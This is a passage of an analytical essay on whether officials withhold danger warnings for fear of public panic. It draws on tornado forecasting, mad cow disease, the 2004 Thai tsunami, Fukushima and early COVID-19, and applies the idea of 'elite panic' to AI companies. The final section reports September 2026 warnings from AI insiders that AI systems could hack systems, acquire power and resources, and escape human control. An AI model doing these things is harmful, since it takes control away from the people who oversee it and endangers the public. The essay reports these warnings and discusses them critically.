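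Fischer and Drain (1993), in *Local Offices of Emergency Preparedness (LEMA) Belief in Disaster Mythology*, tested 54 local emergency managers in a Midwestern US state on how people behave in disasters. The managers scored 65 percent on average, equivalent to a D, and expected the public to panic. But they did better than managers had about 15 years earlier, and those with more education, training and experience understood disaster behavior more accurately.

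Many people hold these beliefs before they start work. In *Misconception as a Barrier to Teaching about Disasters*, Alexander (2007) put 19 statements to students in Massachusetts and trainee emergency workers in Italy. Belief in widespread panic and looting was strong in both groups.

Israeli emergency workers gave the answers furthest from the research. In early 2024, Alkalai Tavori and Adini surveyed 516 police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff and 504 members of the public for *Unraveling myths*. Of the emergency workers, 90.1 percent agreed that panic is common in disasters, compared with 83.7 percent of the public. Most emergency workers (62.4 percent) and most of the public (58.1 percent) also agreed that giving people minimal information reduces panic, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

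These figures probably exaggerate the belief. The survey took place less than four months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the emergency workers were recruited through a chain of personal contacts. The questionnaire asked about events that leave people only a limited time to flee, which is close to the situation in which Quarantelli thought panic flight possible. It also didn't define "panic", so anyone who took the word to mean strong fear could reasonably agree. And a person can think that silence reduces panic without thinking that officials should keep silent.

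Alkalai Tavori and Adini also summarise recent surveys from Japan and Germany. In Japan, belief in panic was somewhat weaker among 401 municipal disaster officials than among 600 members of the public. German rescue workers considered panic rare but still feared it and planned for it. In Berlin, 62.3 percent of residents expected most people to panic in a disaster, but no more than 11 percent expected to panic themselves. The gap is so wide that many residents must be overestimating either their own courage or their neighbours' tendency to panic.

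Many officials overestimate panic, but so do many other people, and in Britain and Japan the public overestimates it more than officials do. An explanation that applies only to people in power can't account for the public's overestimates.

### Elite panic

Lee Clarke, the sociologist who wrote *Panic*, later turned to the behaviour of elites, meaning people in authority, with his Rutgers University colleague Caron Chess. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, observe that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. They propose three relationships between elites and panic, and the term "elite panic" covers all of them:

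- **Elites fear panic.** In the late 1990s, John Koskinen led the US government's preparations for the Y2K bug, a fault that could have made computers misread the year 2000. As the date approached, he worried less about the machines than about the public, and said that "overreaction becomes one of the biggest remaining problems".
- **Elites cause panic.** Police in Ghana did this in 2001 when they fired tear gas into a football crowd whose exits were locked.
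- **Elites panic.** During the swine flu outbreak of 2009, zookeepers in Kabul quarantined Afghanistan's only pig, which Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* describes as an overreaction.

These examples show how broadly the term "elite panic" is used. Koskinen's worry was partly reasonable, because a run on the banks was possible even if every computer worked. The Ghanaian police made people flee by using tear gas, but fleeing tear gas is not irrational. The zookeepers who isolated a pig hardly count as an elite, and they harmed nobody. Officials who fear panic are mistaken only if the public would have stayed calm.

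### The anthrax letters

Clarke and Chess developed the idea from their research on the anthrax attacks of 2001. That autumn, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Anthrax is usually curable when it infects the skin but much more dangerous when it infects the lungs. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) reports 22 cases and 5 deaths from the attacks.

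According to the Center for Health Security (2022), a mail carrier in West Trenton, New Jersey, went to hospital on October 1 with a sore on her arm. Four days later, a newspaper photo editor in Florida became the first person to die. On October 12, the television newsreader Tom Brokaw handed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) a letter postmarked in Trenton.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to judge how dangerous this letter was without examining it. The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble* reports that the CDC's liaison with the FBI saw only photographs of it. The agency concluded from these photographs, media accounts and conference calls that the letter was "only risky to those who opened it".

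On October 15, an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened another anthrax letter on Capitol Hill. The authorities tested the staff and gave them antibiotics, and the House of Representatives shut down for several days. The Senate kept meeting, which annoyed House staff, who thought it made them look timid. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, writes that the government went into "full panic reaction" and even tested the police dogs.

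Officials meanwhile reassured the postal workers who had handled the same letter. By October 18, several postal workers in New Jersey had suspicious sores, although they had handled only sealed mail. The Brentwood sorting office in Washington, which had processed the Daschle letter, stayed open until October 21. Two of its workers, Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, died on October 21 and 22. The sorting machines had forced spores through the envelope's paper.

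The public was worried, but most people responded by looking for information. In *Call-Tracking Data and the Public Health Response to Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax*, Mott, Treadwell and colleagues (2002) analysed 11,063 calls to the CDC's emergency centre over five weeks, or about 316 a day. About 58 percent were questions about anthrax vaccines, and 27 percent were about preventing bioterrorism or using protective equipment. Only 226 callers, about 2 percent, reported an illness compatible with anthrax or direct exposure to a contaminated place.

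Some people also disinfected their post or stocked up on Cipro, the antibiotic doctors were using against anthrax. Sandman and Lanard regard this as an overreaction that helped people get used to the threat, but hoarding Cipro could have left exposed people without it. Supplies seem to have held up at least in New York, since doctors there prescribed a full 60-day course to more than 2,200 exposed people.

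Not everyone who saw panic concluded that officials should say less. According to The Nation's *Anthrax Anxiety*, the biodefence expert Tara O'Toole said at the time that the public was panicking, but she argued that people desperately needed information. Past disasters, she said, had shown that people do better with more of it, even when it is disturbing.

Clarke and Chess's study compared four places in New Jersey: one with several cases of anthrax, one with a suspected case, one with two false reports and one with none. The team interviewed more than 50 health officials, police officers, doctors and other decision makers. START, the terrorism research consortium that supported the work, summarised it in *Effective Organizational Communication During Crises*, which describes mostly ordinary problems of organisation rather than elite panic. People did not know who was responsible for what,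 and agencies failed to decide which audiences to reach first. Relations between local police and health agencies were often good. The summary lists elite panic last among its findings and says that the concept needs more research.

The deadliest error in the case was the CDC's belief that a sealed letter could not kill. The CDC was therefore not hiding the danger to keep people calm. The mistake also helps explain why Senate staff and postal workers were treated differently, since the letter was open in the senator's office but sealed at the sorting office. Privilege may also have played a part. A better criticism is that officials held on to their theory too long, because the New Jersey workers' sores gave them reason to doubt it three days before Brentwood closed.

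It is also doubtful that Congress panicked. The politicians who left the House did so as a precaution against a real danger, and they harmed nobody. Researchers who say that running from a collapsing tower is not in itself panic should apply the same standard to politicians.

### Looting, force and "panic panic"

Other writers use "elite panic" more broadly. The disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney uses it for officials' fear of social disorder, poor people and minorities, their obsession with looting, their reliance on rumour and their readiness to use deadly force. The writer Rebecca Solnit popularised this sense in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), a history of how communities respond to disasters. In an interview reproduced in Schneier's *Elite Panic* (2013), Solnit says that elites "believe that only their power keeps the rest of us in line".

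After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, Mayor Eugene Schmitz authorised troops and police to kill looters. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials repeated rumours of mass violence that turned out to be false or greatly exaggerated. Drury and colleagues cite Tierney and Solnit for the claim that the authorities used the expectation of looting to justify a military response when people needed humanitarian help. In Drury and colleagues' own survey, belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 percent of the variation in support for coercion.

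An official who expects looting might send soldiers to enforce the law, while one who expects panic flight might keep quiet so that people don't trample each other. Evidence from New Orleans about soldiers and looters is therefore little help in judging whether officials withhold warnings for fear of panic.

Solnit's claim is also harder to test. According to the Cato Institute's *elite panic*, Solnit describes a stereotype in which the public are either wolves or sheep. Every group in the British survey rejected the idea that survivors wait helplessly for rescue, so the sheep stereotype had little support there. A commenter on Schneier's post complained that "elite" was defined so loosely that it could include Solnit. The same commenter recalled that many of the exaggerated reports from New Orleans attacked the authorities for letting order collapse, rather than attacking the poor. These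 are only a blog reader's remarks, but the loose definition is a real problem, because if critics can decide after a disaster who counts as the elite, they can find elite panic in almost any disaster.

Sandman and Lanard use the term "panic panic" for the panicky feelings of officials who wrongly believe the public is about to panic, and for the unwise things they then do to calm it. Their explanation is mainly psychological. A local health officer facing a first crisis may fear getting the data wrong, failing in public or losing the job. Some officials admit these fears to themselves, but others project them onto the public.

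Sandman and Lanard had seen both reactions in emails that officials sent them late at night. Some officials wrote that they had no idea what they were doing, then got some sleep and gave good press conferences. Others wrote that everyone was panicking, and cited as evidence either empty shops, because people were staying at home, or crowded ones, because people were buying supplies.

"Panic panic" can therefore affect a health officer who has no political power to protect, and the idea doesn't depend on a theory of class. But the evidence for projection is a set of emails and how two consultants, Sandman and Lanard, read them. They concede that the officials might instead be rehearsing for a panic they know is unlikely.

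### Why the belief persists

Films and news reports may lead officials to expect panic, because most people have seen far more disasters on screen than in person. Alexander blames the mass media for continually spreading such misconceptions. When researchers reported that hormone replacement therapy increased the risk of breast cancer, newspapers in several countries ran headlines about panic, most of which told women not to panic. Sandman and Lanard found one editorial that expected women to discuss the matter calmly with their doctors.

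However, there is little direct evidence that the media cause the belief. According to Alkalai Tavori and Adini, differences in media use, personality and culture explain very little of the variation in who believes in disaster myths. The media could still be a cause, because if nearly everyone has seen the same kind of film, films could explain why most people believe in panic without explaining why some believe in it more than others.

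Experience does not reliably correct the belief that people will panic. In the British survey, people who had been through several emergencies held much the same views as people who had been through none, although only 183 respondents answered the question about experience. Among the American emergency managers, those with more experience did hold more accurate views. Alkalai Tavori and Adini suggest that emergency services rarely review how the public behaved, so their staff get little feedback. A firefighter who expects panic may see people running and take that as confirmation, without learning that they were running to fetch their children.

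Officials also fear being blamed for causing alarm if they warn people and the danger comes to nothing. A warning can look just as unnecessary if people heed it and escape harm. Sandman and Lanard note that some people accused the World Health Organization of causing needless fear when it first warned about SARS, and that Canadian officials attacked it for damaging tourism when it advised travellers to avoid Toronto. Officials can also find it humiliating when people ignore their reassurances, since buying Cipro after being told not to, for example, suggests distrust of the advice.

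Fear of blame explains why an official might prefer silence, but not why anyone would believe the public would panic. An official who mainly fears criticism can still claim to be preventing panic, which sounds more public-spirited. Silence can also damage an official's career, since people are usually angrier with officials who failed to warn them than with those who warned too much.

A more political explanation is that the belief in mass panic protects officials' authority. If ordinary people panic in a crisis, experts should take charge, control the information and tell everyone else what to do. *Scrap the Myth of Panic*, a Scholar's Stage essay that draws on Clarke and Chess, argues that leaders know the public will judge them by how they handle a disaster they cannot control, and that they feel even more helpless when citizens organise their own rescue.

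The British data offer some support for the idea that officials invented the belief in panic to protect their power, because people who believed in panic were more likely to want the emergency services to have exclusive control. But the public believed in panic more than the police did, and also wanted exclusive control more. If officials had invented the belief, the police should hold it most strongly. The desire to protect power better explains why organisations use a belief that most people already share.

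Panic is also a convenient explanation after people have died. Drury and colleagues note that talk of mass panic can shift blame from managers to the crowd, as when the grand jury blamed the victims of the Supper Club fire. A building's owner would rather talk about the crowd's behavior than about locked doors. Such explanations would keep the idea of panic in newspapers and official reports, where later officials will read it.

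Some officials have a better reason to think about panic. Like the German rescue workers, they may know that it is rare and still plan for it, as engineers plan for once-a-century floods. That is sensible if the plan is to widen exits and give clear instructions. But withholding information also reduces people's chances of survival in all the emergencies where nobody would have panicked.

### Testing the idea of elite panic

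Clarke and Chess call their own argument "evocative, not definitive" and a "controversial claim". Both descriptions are fair, because the argument covers three relationships between elites and panic, and a critic can find at least one of them in almost anything an official does. The critic can say that an official who reassures people fears panic, that one who warns them causes it, and that one who closes a building is panicking. Reason magazine applied the idea to governments that had exaggerated the danger of swine flu, while Sandman and Lanard complain about officials who are too reassuring.

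The claim becomes testable if it is limited to the first relationship and to the withholding of information. An investigator would then have to establish that:

1. the official knew about the danger;
2. the official expected the public to panic;
3. this expectation was the reason for keeping quiet, and not ignorance, embarrassment, legal advice or money.

The CDC's judgement about the Brokaw letter fails at the first step. In other cases, the third step is usually the hardest, because motives leave little evidence and people describe their own favourably afterwards. An official who says "I didn't want to cause a panic" may be telling the truth or may be choosing the most respectable excuse available. The best evidence is a memo, email or recording from the time of the decision, and such records exist for a few cases of withheld warnings.

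### Does elite panic fit AI companies?

Like officials who withhold warnings, AI executives know things the public does not. Axios pointed out in September 2026 that the large AI companies work with unreleased models for weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months in advance. The executives are therefore often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe.

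The same article, published two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, said that the companies were "in full panic". They feared that the public disliked AI and hated data centres, and did not know how to present the technology's benefits amid stories of disaster. According to Axios, their worst case was losing "full control of the politics", with both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election. The article names no executive as its source, so this is a journalist's account of a mood, and worrying about public image is not panic in the strict sense.

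If the account is right, the companies feared the public's decisions rather than mass panic. An executive who fears panic is afraid for the public, and thinks frightened listeners will hurt themselves or each other. One who fears the public's decisions thinks listeners will vote for politicians who restrict the company. Suppose voters heard a frank warning, stayed calm, studied the evidence for a year and then chose to halt the development of more powerful AI. The executive who feared panic would be relieved, but the one who feared the public's decisions would be at least as worried as before.

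Only fear for the public supports the argument from panic. If the danger is real, voters who accept a warning and demand regulation are serving its purpose, so their response counts among its benefits. An executive may sincerely believe that voters would choose badly, for example by supporting a hasty law that makes AI more dangerous, but that claim would need evidence about legislation rather than about stampedes.

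The companies' record does not fit the first of Clarke and Chess's relationships very well either. Axios writes that Dario Amodei and many others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years, which people afraid of causing panic would be unlikely to do. The article also suggests a simpler reason for caution: such warnings invite suspicions of hypocrisy or marketing.

The idea that elites themselves panic may be the most relevant, though not in the sense that Axios meant. Suppose the heads of several companies believe that AI could kill everyone, and each builds it faster because a rival might get there first. Their shared fear would be making them reckless and endangering others, which is closer to mass panic than anything the public did during the anthrax attacks. It would also resemble a bank run, since each company's haste gives the others a reason to hurry. But ambition and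 the prospect of enormous profits would produce the same race, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is driving the companies.

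## What happened when warnings were withheld to prevent panic

Officials in several countries have kept quiet about a danger, or played it down, and given fear of panic as a reason. These cases test premise 3, that a panic would do more harm than the warning does good, and premise 4, that silence prevents the harm and no milder measure would. They are good tests only if the officials knew of the danger and fear of panic was their real reason, and both are often in doubt.

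### The word "tornado"

In the 1880s the US Army Signal Corps made the country's weather forecasts. One of its sergeants, John Finley, recruited more than 2,000 volunteers to report tornadoes, worked out which weather patterns produced them, and began issuing experimental alerts. The Corps then banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts, which kept Finley's predictions from the public after 1886 (Corfidi 1999, *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center*). The chief signal officer believed that the public fear a prediction caused "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself".

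The civilian Weather Bureau took over in 1890 and kept the ban until 1938. Forecasters could still hint at the danger. On the morning of May 27, 1896, the forecast mentioned "destructive" local storms, and a tornado then hit St. Louis and East St. Louis. *A Brief History of Deaths from Tornadoes in the United States* (Brooks and Doswell, 2001) gives the death toll as 255.

The evidence that officials feared panic is unusually good here, because they wrote it down at the time. Corfidi and NOAA, the agency that now runs the weather service, report that officials also doubted they could forecast tornadoes accurately. That doubt was fair, since by Finley's own tally, 28 of 100 tornado predictions for particular districts in the spring of 1884 came true.

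The claims about public fear were much weaker. J. I. Widmeyer, who ran the Bureau's Oklahoma section in the 1890s, complained that residents fled to caves and cellars whenever a thunderstorm appeared, and thought the damp in storm shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history. As late as 1952 Ivan Tannehill, the Bureau's head of forecasting, argued that hysteria over forecasts would probably kill more people than tornadoes, because each tornado hits such a small area. The Bureau had some evidence of alarm, since a few communities had reacted to rumours of tornadoes with what Corfidi calls near panic, but they had almost no official forecasts to check the rumours against.

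Military forecasts led the Weather Bureau to start warning the public about tornadoes. On March 20, 1948, a tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning, caused more than $10 million in damage and injured several people. Two officers studied the conditions and, five days later, forecast another. It came that evening and did $6 million in damage, but the base had prepared and nobody was hurt. The Air Force began forecasting tornadoes for its other bases, and in March 1952 it became known that it had warned bases in the South of an outbreak but not the people living around them. Under pressure from the public and Congress, the Weather Bureau issued its first public tornado bulletin on March 17.

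No tornado appeared in the area covered by the first bulletin. The second, four days later, correctly covered much of an outbreak that killed 204 people. Corfidi blames the death toll partly on poor communications and preparation. His history records no mass panic over the bulletins. By the late 1950s, successful forecasts had removed most of the public's doubts, and an education campaign had made the forecasts less alarming. The only notable complaint came from a writer in Tulsa who feared for Oklahoma's reputation. This is direct evidence against premise 4, since the Bureau found a way of warning people that did less harm than silence.

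The number of lives the change saved is harder to estimate. Brooks and Doswell find that tornadoes killed about 1.8 people per million in 1925 and 0.12 per million in 2000, a fifteenfold fall. But the fall began 13 years before the ban ended and 27 years before the first public bulletin. If the rate dropped by the same percentage every year, it had already fallen by about 60 percent when the bulletins started. Better communications, networks of storm spotters and sturdier buildings also helped, and Brooks and Doswell decline to say how much of the improvement was due to forecasting. In a different analysis, covering 1808 to 2017 and reported in the earth science magazine Eos, researchers found a sevenfold fall and credited it mainly to better prediction and warning. Brooks and Doswell's caution seems wiser, because the death rate was falling long before public warnings began.

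Tornadoes killed an average of 54 Americans a year between 1976 and 2000. For Tannehill's prediction to be right, fear of the forecasts would have had to kill more than 50 people a year, and nobody has reported deaths on that scale.

### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. For the next nine years, ministers told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people.

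An official inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips spent two and a half years investigating the British government's handling of mad cow disease. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* describes its findings, published in October 2000, by which time 77 people had died. Phillips concluded that ministers and civil servants had not deliberately lied, but that their campaign of reassurance, meant to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, had been a mistake.

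Ministers believed the risk to people was remote, as their scientific advisers had told them. The case is therefore a poor comparison for someone keeping quiet about a danger they think is serious. The "panic" ministers feared was mostly a fall in beef sales. A family that switches to chicken because of an uncertain risk may hurt farmers, but is hardly being reckless.

In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and other risky cattle tissue from human food, a sensible precaution that probably saved lives. Phillips's most useful finding is that officials had failed to explain the possible danger even to the people who had to apply and enforce such rules, and enforcement was slack. When ministers assured shoppers that beef was perfectly safe, they also gave slaughterhouse workers little reason to take care in removing spinal cord, which weakened the protection.

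Nobody knows how many of the deaths this caused. Some victims must have eaten infected meat before anyone had identified the disease, and no warning could have helped them. Ministers had hoped to avoid economic damage, but the European Union banned exports of British beef in 1996, and Britain destroyed millions of older cattle. According to the inquiry, people felt betrayed by the announcement, and the government also lost credibility on other risks.

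### The 2004 tsunami in Thailand

The earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami struck off Sumatra shortly before 8 am Thai time on December 26, 2004. Thailand's Meteorological Department knew about it by 8:10, roughly an hour before the first waves, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Tsunami Risk Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2005). Staff discussed whether the sea might be dangerous but issued no national warning. Two weeks later, Fox News' *Thai Predicted Tsunami No One Listened* put the toll in Thailand at 5,300 dead and 3,600 missing.

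One of the department's seismologists, Sumalee Prachuab, told the Financial Times that few undersea earthquakes can be known in advance to cause a tsunami, and that if the department warned of a mere possibility, "people will panic very much". Sandman and Lanard conclude that the myth of panic killed people that day. Other accounts from the same department point elsewhere:

- An official quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Thailand Held Off Warning to Protect Tourism Industry* (2004) explained that a false alarm would have been "the death of tourism in those areas".
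- A source who attended the meeting told Rojanaphruk (2004), in *Warning rejected to protect tourism*, that the department itself could go under if it ordered an evacuation and no wave came. Its head, Supharerk, denied that tourism had entered the discussion.
- The department also pleaded ignorance, since it could not tell how big the waves would be.

All of these statements came after the disaster, when everyone had reason to choose their words carefully. Fear of panic was probably one of several motives. Fear of blame may have been stronger, because these officials had seen what happened to the last person who gave a warning.

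Smith Thammasaroj, a former head of Thailand's Meteorological Department, had warned in a 1998 speech that a tsunami like the one that had just killed more than 2,000 people in Papua New Guinea could hit Thailand. According to *2004*, an account of the tsunami that struck Thailand that year, newspapers spread his warning, and villagers on the west coast thought a wave was coming and ran for the hills. Some had traffic accidents. Tourists checked out of their hotels. No wave came, and furious hoteliers and officials drove Smith into retirement.

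This is one of the better examples in favor of withholding warnings. A general warning about the future turned into an alarm about that afternoon, and people came to some harm. But the harm was minor compared with that of 2004, and the alarm's worst consequence may have been the lesson Smith's successors drew from his punishment.

The government brought Smith back to build a warning system and investigate what had gone wrong, but he then announced that the findings would be kept from the public. According to The Thaiger's *Tsunami blame report to be buried*, he feared that some 60 relatives of dead Western tourists would use them in a lawsuit. That decision lost the best chance of establishing why the department kept quiet.

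Most other countries around the Indian Ocean had no warning to withhold. Scientists in Hawaii knew about the earthquake but had no instruments in that ocean to detect a wave. They said they also had no telephone numbers for the right officials.

India's government made the opposite mistake four days later when it warned that aftershocks might cause a second tsunami. Tens of thousands of people left the coast, some jostling for places on trucks, and there were a few traffic accidents. No tsunami came. Newspapers called the evacuation panic, but people were following their government's advice, days after a wave had destroyed the same shore.

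### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

SPEEDI was a Japanese computer system for predicting where the wind would carry radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant. When the tsunami of March 11, 2011 cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi, the system lost its data on how much radiation was escaping. Its operators ran it anyway, assuming a release of one unit an hour. The resulting maps showed which direction the radiation would spread, but not what dose people would receive.

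The government published the first SPEEDI results on March 23 and began publishing most of the rest in late April. The science ministry had already given the forecasts to the US military, through the foreign ministry, on March 14. Thousands of people from the town of Namie had taken refuge in its Tsushima district, northwest of the plant. On March 15 the wind turned toward Tsushima, and rain and snow brought down some of the accident's heaviest fallout there.

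On May 2 Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, apologised for the delay and said officials had been afraid of causing panic. He was close to the decision and stated the motive clearly, but he did so seven weeks later. The official investigations describe something closer to confusion. Agencies disagreed about whose job it was to use the forecasts, and no one took responsibility for releasing them.

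The investigators also disagreed about how much the silence mattered. A government-appointed committee concluded that even maps that didn't show doses could have helped towns choose when to leave and in which direction. A commission set up by Japan's parliament considered the forecasts too unreliable to decide which areas to evacuate. They can both be right, because a map that can't define a danger zone may still help a mayor decide which road to avoid. But the wind changed several times that week, and a forecast for the day Namie's residents left would not have described conditions on the day the fallout arrived.

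The United Nations committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute to the radiation, and expects none large enough to detect. The hurried evacuation was more dangerous. The parliamentary commission counted at least 60 hospital and nursing-home patients who died in connection with it by the end of March. A franker government might have sent people in a better direction, but more people could have died if it had also prompted many more frail patients to leave. Withholding the forecasts clearly damaged trust. Namie's mayor, Tamotsu Baba, compared it to murder.

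For months, the government also hid a worst-case scenario, prepared in late March by the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, in which evacuation might have extended to Tokyo. Hosono later said that publishing it would have caused needless worry. This secrecy is easier to defend, because the worst case did not happen and planners expected that people would have had time to leave if the situation had deteriorated.

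### Early COVID-19 in China and the United States

Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* collects examples of officials who played down the coronavirus in early 2020. A nurse in Wuhan wrote that hospital managers knew the virus could pass between people but refused to let staff wear protective clothing because it "might stir up panic". China's National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish the virus's genetic sequence without permission. The country's top health official privately told the health system to expect its most severe challenge since SARS, while official spokespeople still called sustained spread between people unlikely. In late January, Chinese officials told the World Health Organization that they needed help informing the public without causing panic.

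The nurse's message was written at the time and states the reason explicitly, but it only relays what managers said. Local officials also had superiors to please and an important political meeting to get through that month, and the Chinese state controls news even in calm times. The fear of panic could have been sincere and still had little effect on what the censors did.

In a recorded phone call on February 7, 2020, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was "deadly stuff" and worse than a bad flu. In public he predicted that it would disappear, and on March 9 he compared it with ordinary flu. On March 19 he told Woodward, again on tape, that he had wanted to play it down and still did, "because I don't want to create a panic". Palladium attributes a longer version of this remark to the Woodward interviews, but Trump made that version to reporters in September,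 after the recordings had come out. The timing matters because in March he was not yet defending himself against the charge of having misled people.

Trump knew about the danger and was still playing it down when he gave panic as his reason. No other case here meets all the conditions as clearly. But he had an election coming and had spent weeks worrying publicly about the stock market, so by "panic" he may have meant falling share prices.

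The effect of his words is much harder to measure. Epidemiologists at Columbia University estimated that if restrictions had begun one week earlier, roughly half as many Americans would have died by early May 2020. But governors and mayors imposed most of those restrictions, and many of them were reluctant too. New York City's health commissioner argued that fear caused by official messages could do more permanent harm than the virus. When the CDC told Americans in late February to prepare for serious disruption, Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, criticised it for giving people a reason to be afraid. A more candid president might have persuaded some of these officials to act sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

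Frightened people in Wuhan, Milan and New York did not riot or loot when their cities shut down, as Palladium says, but its claim that panic never happens goes too far. People did strip shops of toilet paper, and some abused strangers who looked Chinese. Infection can turn people against each other in a way that a flood doesn't, because any stranger may be a carrier. Palladium cites the historian Samuel Cohn, who searched records of hundreds of epidemics and found that few before the nineteenth century led to violence. The main exception was the persecution that accompanied the Black Death in Germany and the Low Countries. Cholera, smallpox and plague did provoke disorder in the nineteenth century, some of it against heavy-handed health measures.

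### Lost time and lost trust

Withholding a warning most obviously deprives people of time. An hour would have been enough to clear many Thai beaches before the tsunami, and a week mattered a great deal in March 2020. Extra time only helps if people can use it, which is why the tsunami is a damning case against withholding warnings and Fukushima is a less certain one.

Officials who withhold warnings also mislead more people than they intend. The Wuhan managers wanted to keep patients and relatives calm, but they exposed nurses to infection. British ministers meant to reassure shoppers, but slaughterhouse workers heard them too. Officials cannot easily reassure the public while keeping alert everyone who has to protect it, because many of those people learn about the danger from the same broadcasts.

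Distrust comes later, when the facts emerge, as they did in most of these cases. The Air Force's forecasts leaked, Woodward published his recordings, and patients with the new brain disease appeared in hospitals. This counts against the first half of premise 4, because when withheld facts come out, the public is both frightened and deceived. Earlier reassurances may also have encouraged people to go well beyond the official advice after the accident at Three Mile Island. These effects are hard to quantify. People who feel betrayed over beef may already have disliked the government, and for most of these events nobody measured trust before and after in a way that would separate existing dislike from distrust caused by the withholding.

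### When the alarm was the mistake

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. More than 200 soldiers had caught it. The head of the CDC recommended vaccinating the whole population, and on March 24 President Gerald Ford announced on television that the government would try to do so. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so Congress made the government liable for any injuries the vaccine caused.

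Vaccination began in October, and by mid-December about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill, and the government stopped the programme. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and the epidemic never came.

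With hindsight, the warning did real harm and no good, but nobody panicked. The president had invoked the deadliest pandemic of the century, and about four in five Americans still did not get the vaccine. The injuries came from the vaccination policy, which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, thought could have been better. Officials had decided in a single step to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. They could have made it, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. They would have had to be just as open with the public, since no government could secretly order enough vaccine for 200 million people.

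In a more expensive false alarm the same year, French authorities moved about 70,000 people away from La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, for more than three months. The major eruption that some scientists feared did not happen, and the island's economy suffered badly.

Withholding a warning has sometimes ended well. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier found that a strong wind striking the corners of the Citicorp Center, a new 59-storey tower in Manhattan, might bring it down. Welders reinforced the joints at night for about two months while the bank assured reporters there was no danger. A newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet. City officials and the Red Cross drew up plans to evacuate the surrounding streets, and a hurricane that seemed to be heading for New York turned out to sea. The public found out in 1995 from an article in The New Yorker.

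There were some reasons to keep the fault in the Citicorp tower secret. The people who knew about it could repair it themselves within weeks, and weather forecasts would have given some hours' notice of a dangerous wind. But the bank and its engineers exposed thousands of office workers and neighbours to a risk without asking them, and they were also protecting their own reputations.

Palladium's account of New York in 1918 leaves out a similar complication. The city's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, said in August that there was not the slightest danger of an influenza epidemic, and on October 1 that the disease had been checked. Within days the city was reporting about 2,000 new cases in 24 hours. Copeland's reassurances may have led to deaths, but he had also isolated patients and staggered business hours to reduce crowding on trains, and New York ended up with a lower death rate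 than Boston or Philadelphia.

### The silences nobody hears about

Each decision to warn or keep quiet has four possible outcomes, and people do not remember them equally well.

| | The danger arrives | The danger passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials warn** | People escape and soon take it for granted, as at Tinker Air Force Base | A false alarm that people resent, as in Thailand in 1998 |
| **Officials keep quiet** | A scandal and an inquiry, as with BSE | Usually nothing to report |

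Most of the familiar cases of withheld warnings ended in scandal. They show that withholding a warning can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. If officials had kept quiet about a thousand possible dangers and 990 had passed without harm, historians would write about the other ten. The Citicorp affair stayed secret for 17 years, and similar cases may still be secret.

Memory also distorts the record of warnings, because a warning that worked can seem unnecessary afterwards. A fair test would compare the results of issuing and withholding warnings across every case in which officials considered one. The cases would have to be listed before their outcomes were known, and no such list exists.

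A rough calculation can still help. Let *q* be the chance that the danger is real, *M* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, including any panic. Warning does more good than silence when:

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*

Suppose a warning in Thailand would have saved 1,000 of the more than 5,000 people who died, and a false alarm would have killed two people on the roads and done economic damage that the government considered as bad as 20 more deaths. Warning people would then have been the better choice if the chance of a tsunami was above 22 in 1,022, or about 2 percent. These figures are invented, but a false alarm would have to be many times worse to raise that threshold much. If a warning can save only a handful of people, however, and an evacuation puts hundreds of frail patients on the road, officials need to be fairly sure of the danger before issuing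 a warning.

The tornado ban is better evidence than the more dramatic cases. It suffers least from the selection problem because it applied to every storm for half a century, deadly or not. The Bureau then tried the opposite policy on the same public, although deaths had started to fall long before the change.

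## What followed when AI insiders spoke plainly in September 2026

In September 2026 the AI industry moved from silence to warning, as the Weather Bureau had, but faster and in a less orderly way. Within about two weeks, a departing researcher, a senior safety scientist and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI all warned publicly that AI might kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. These warnings came closer than any other event to directly testing premise 1 (that frank statements would greatly frighten many people) and premise 2 (that greatly frightened people commonly panic).

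### The warnings

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on the evening of September 8. He accused executives of softening their language and wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources", and that no other human activity was as dangerous.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger backed Coxon within hours and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) reproduces the full post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Hubinger also wrote in the post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to have one.

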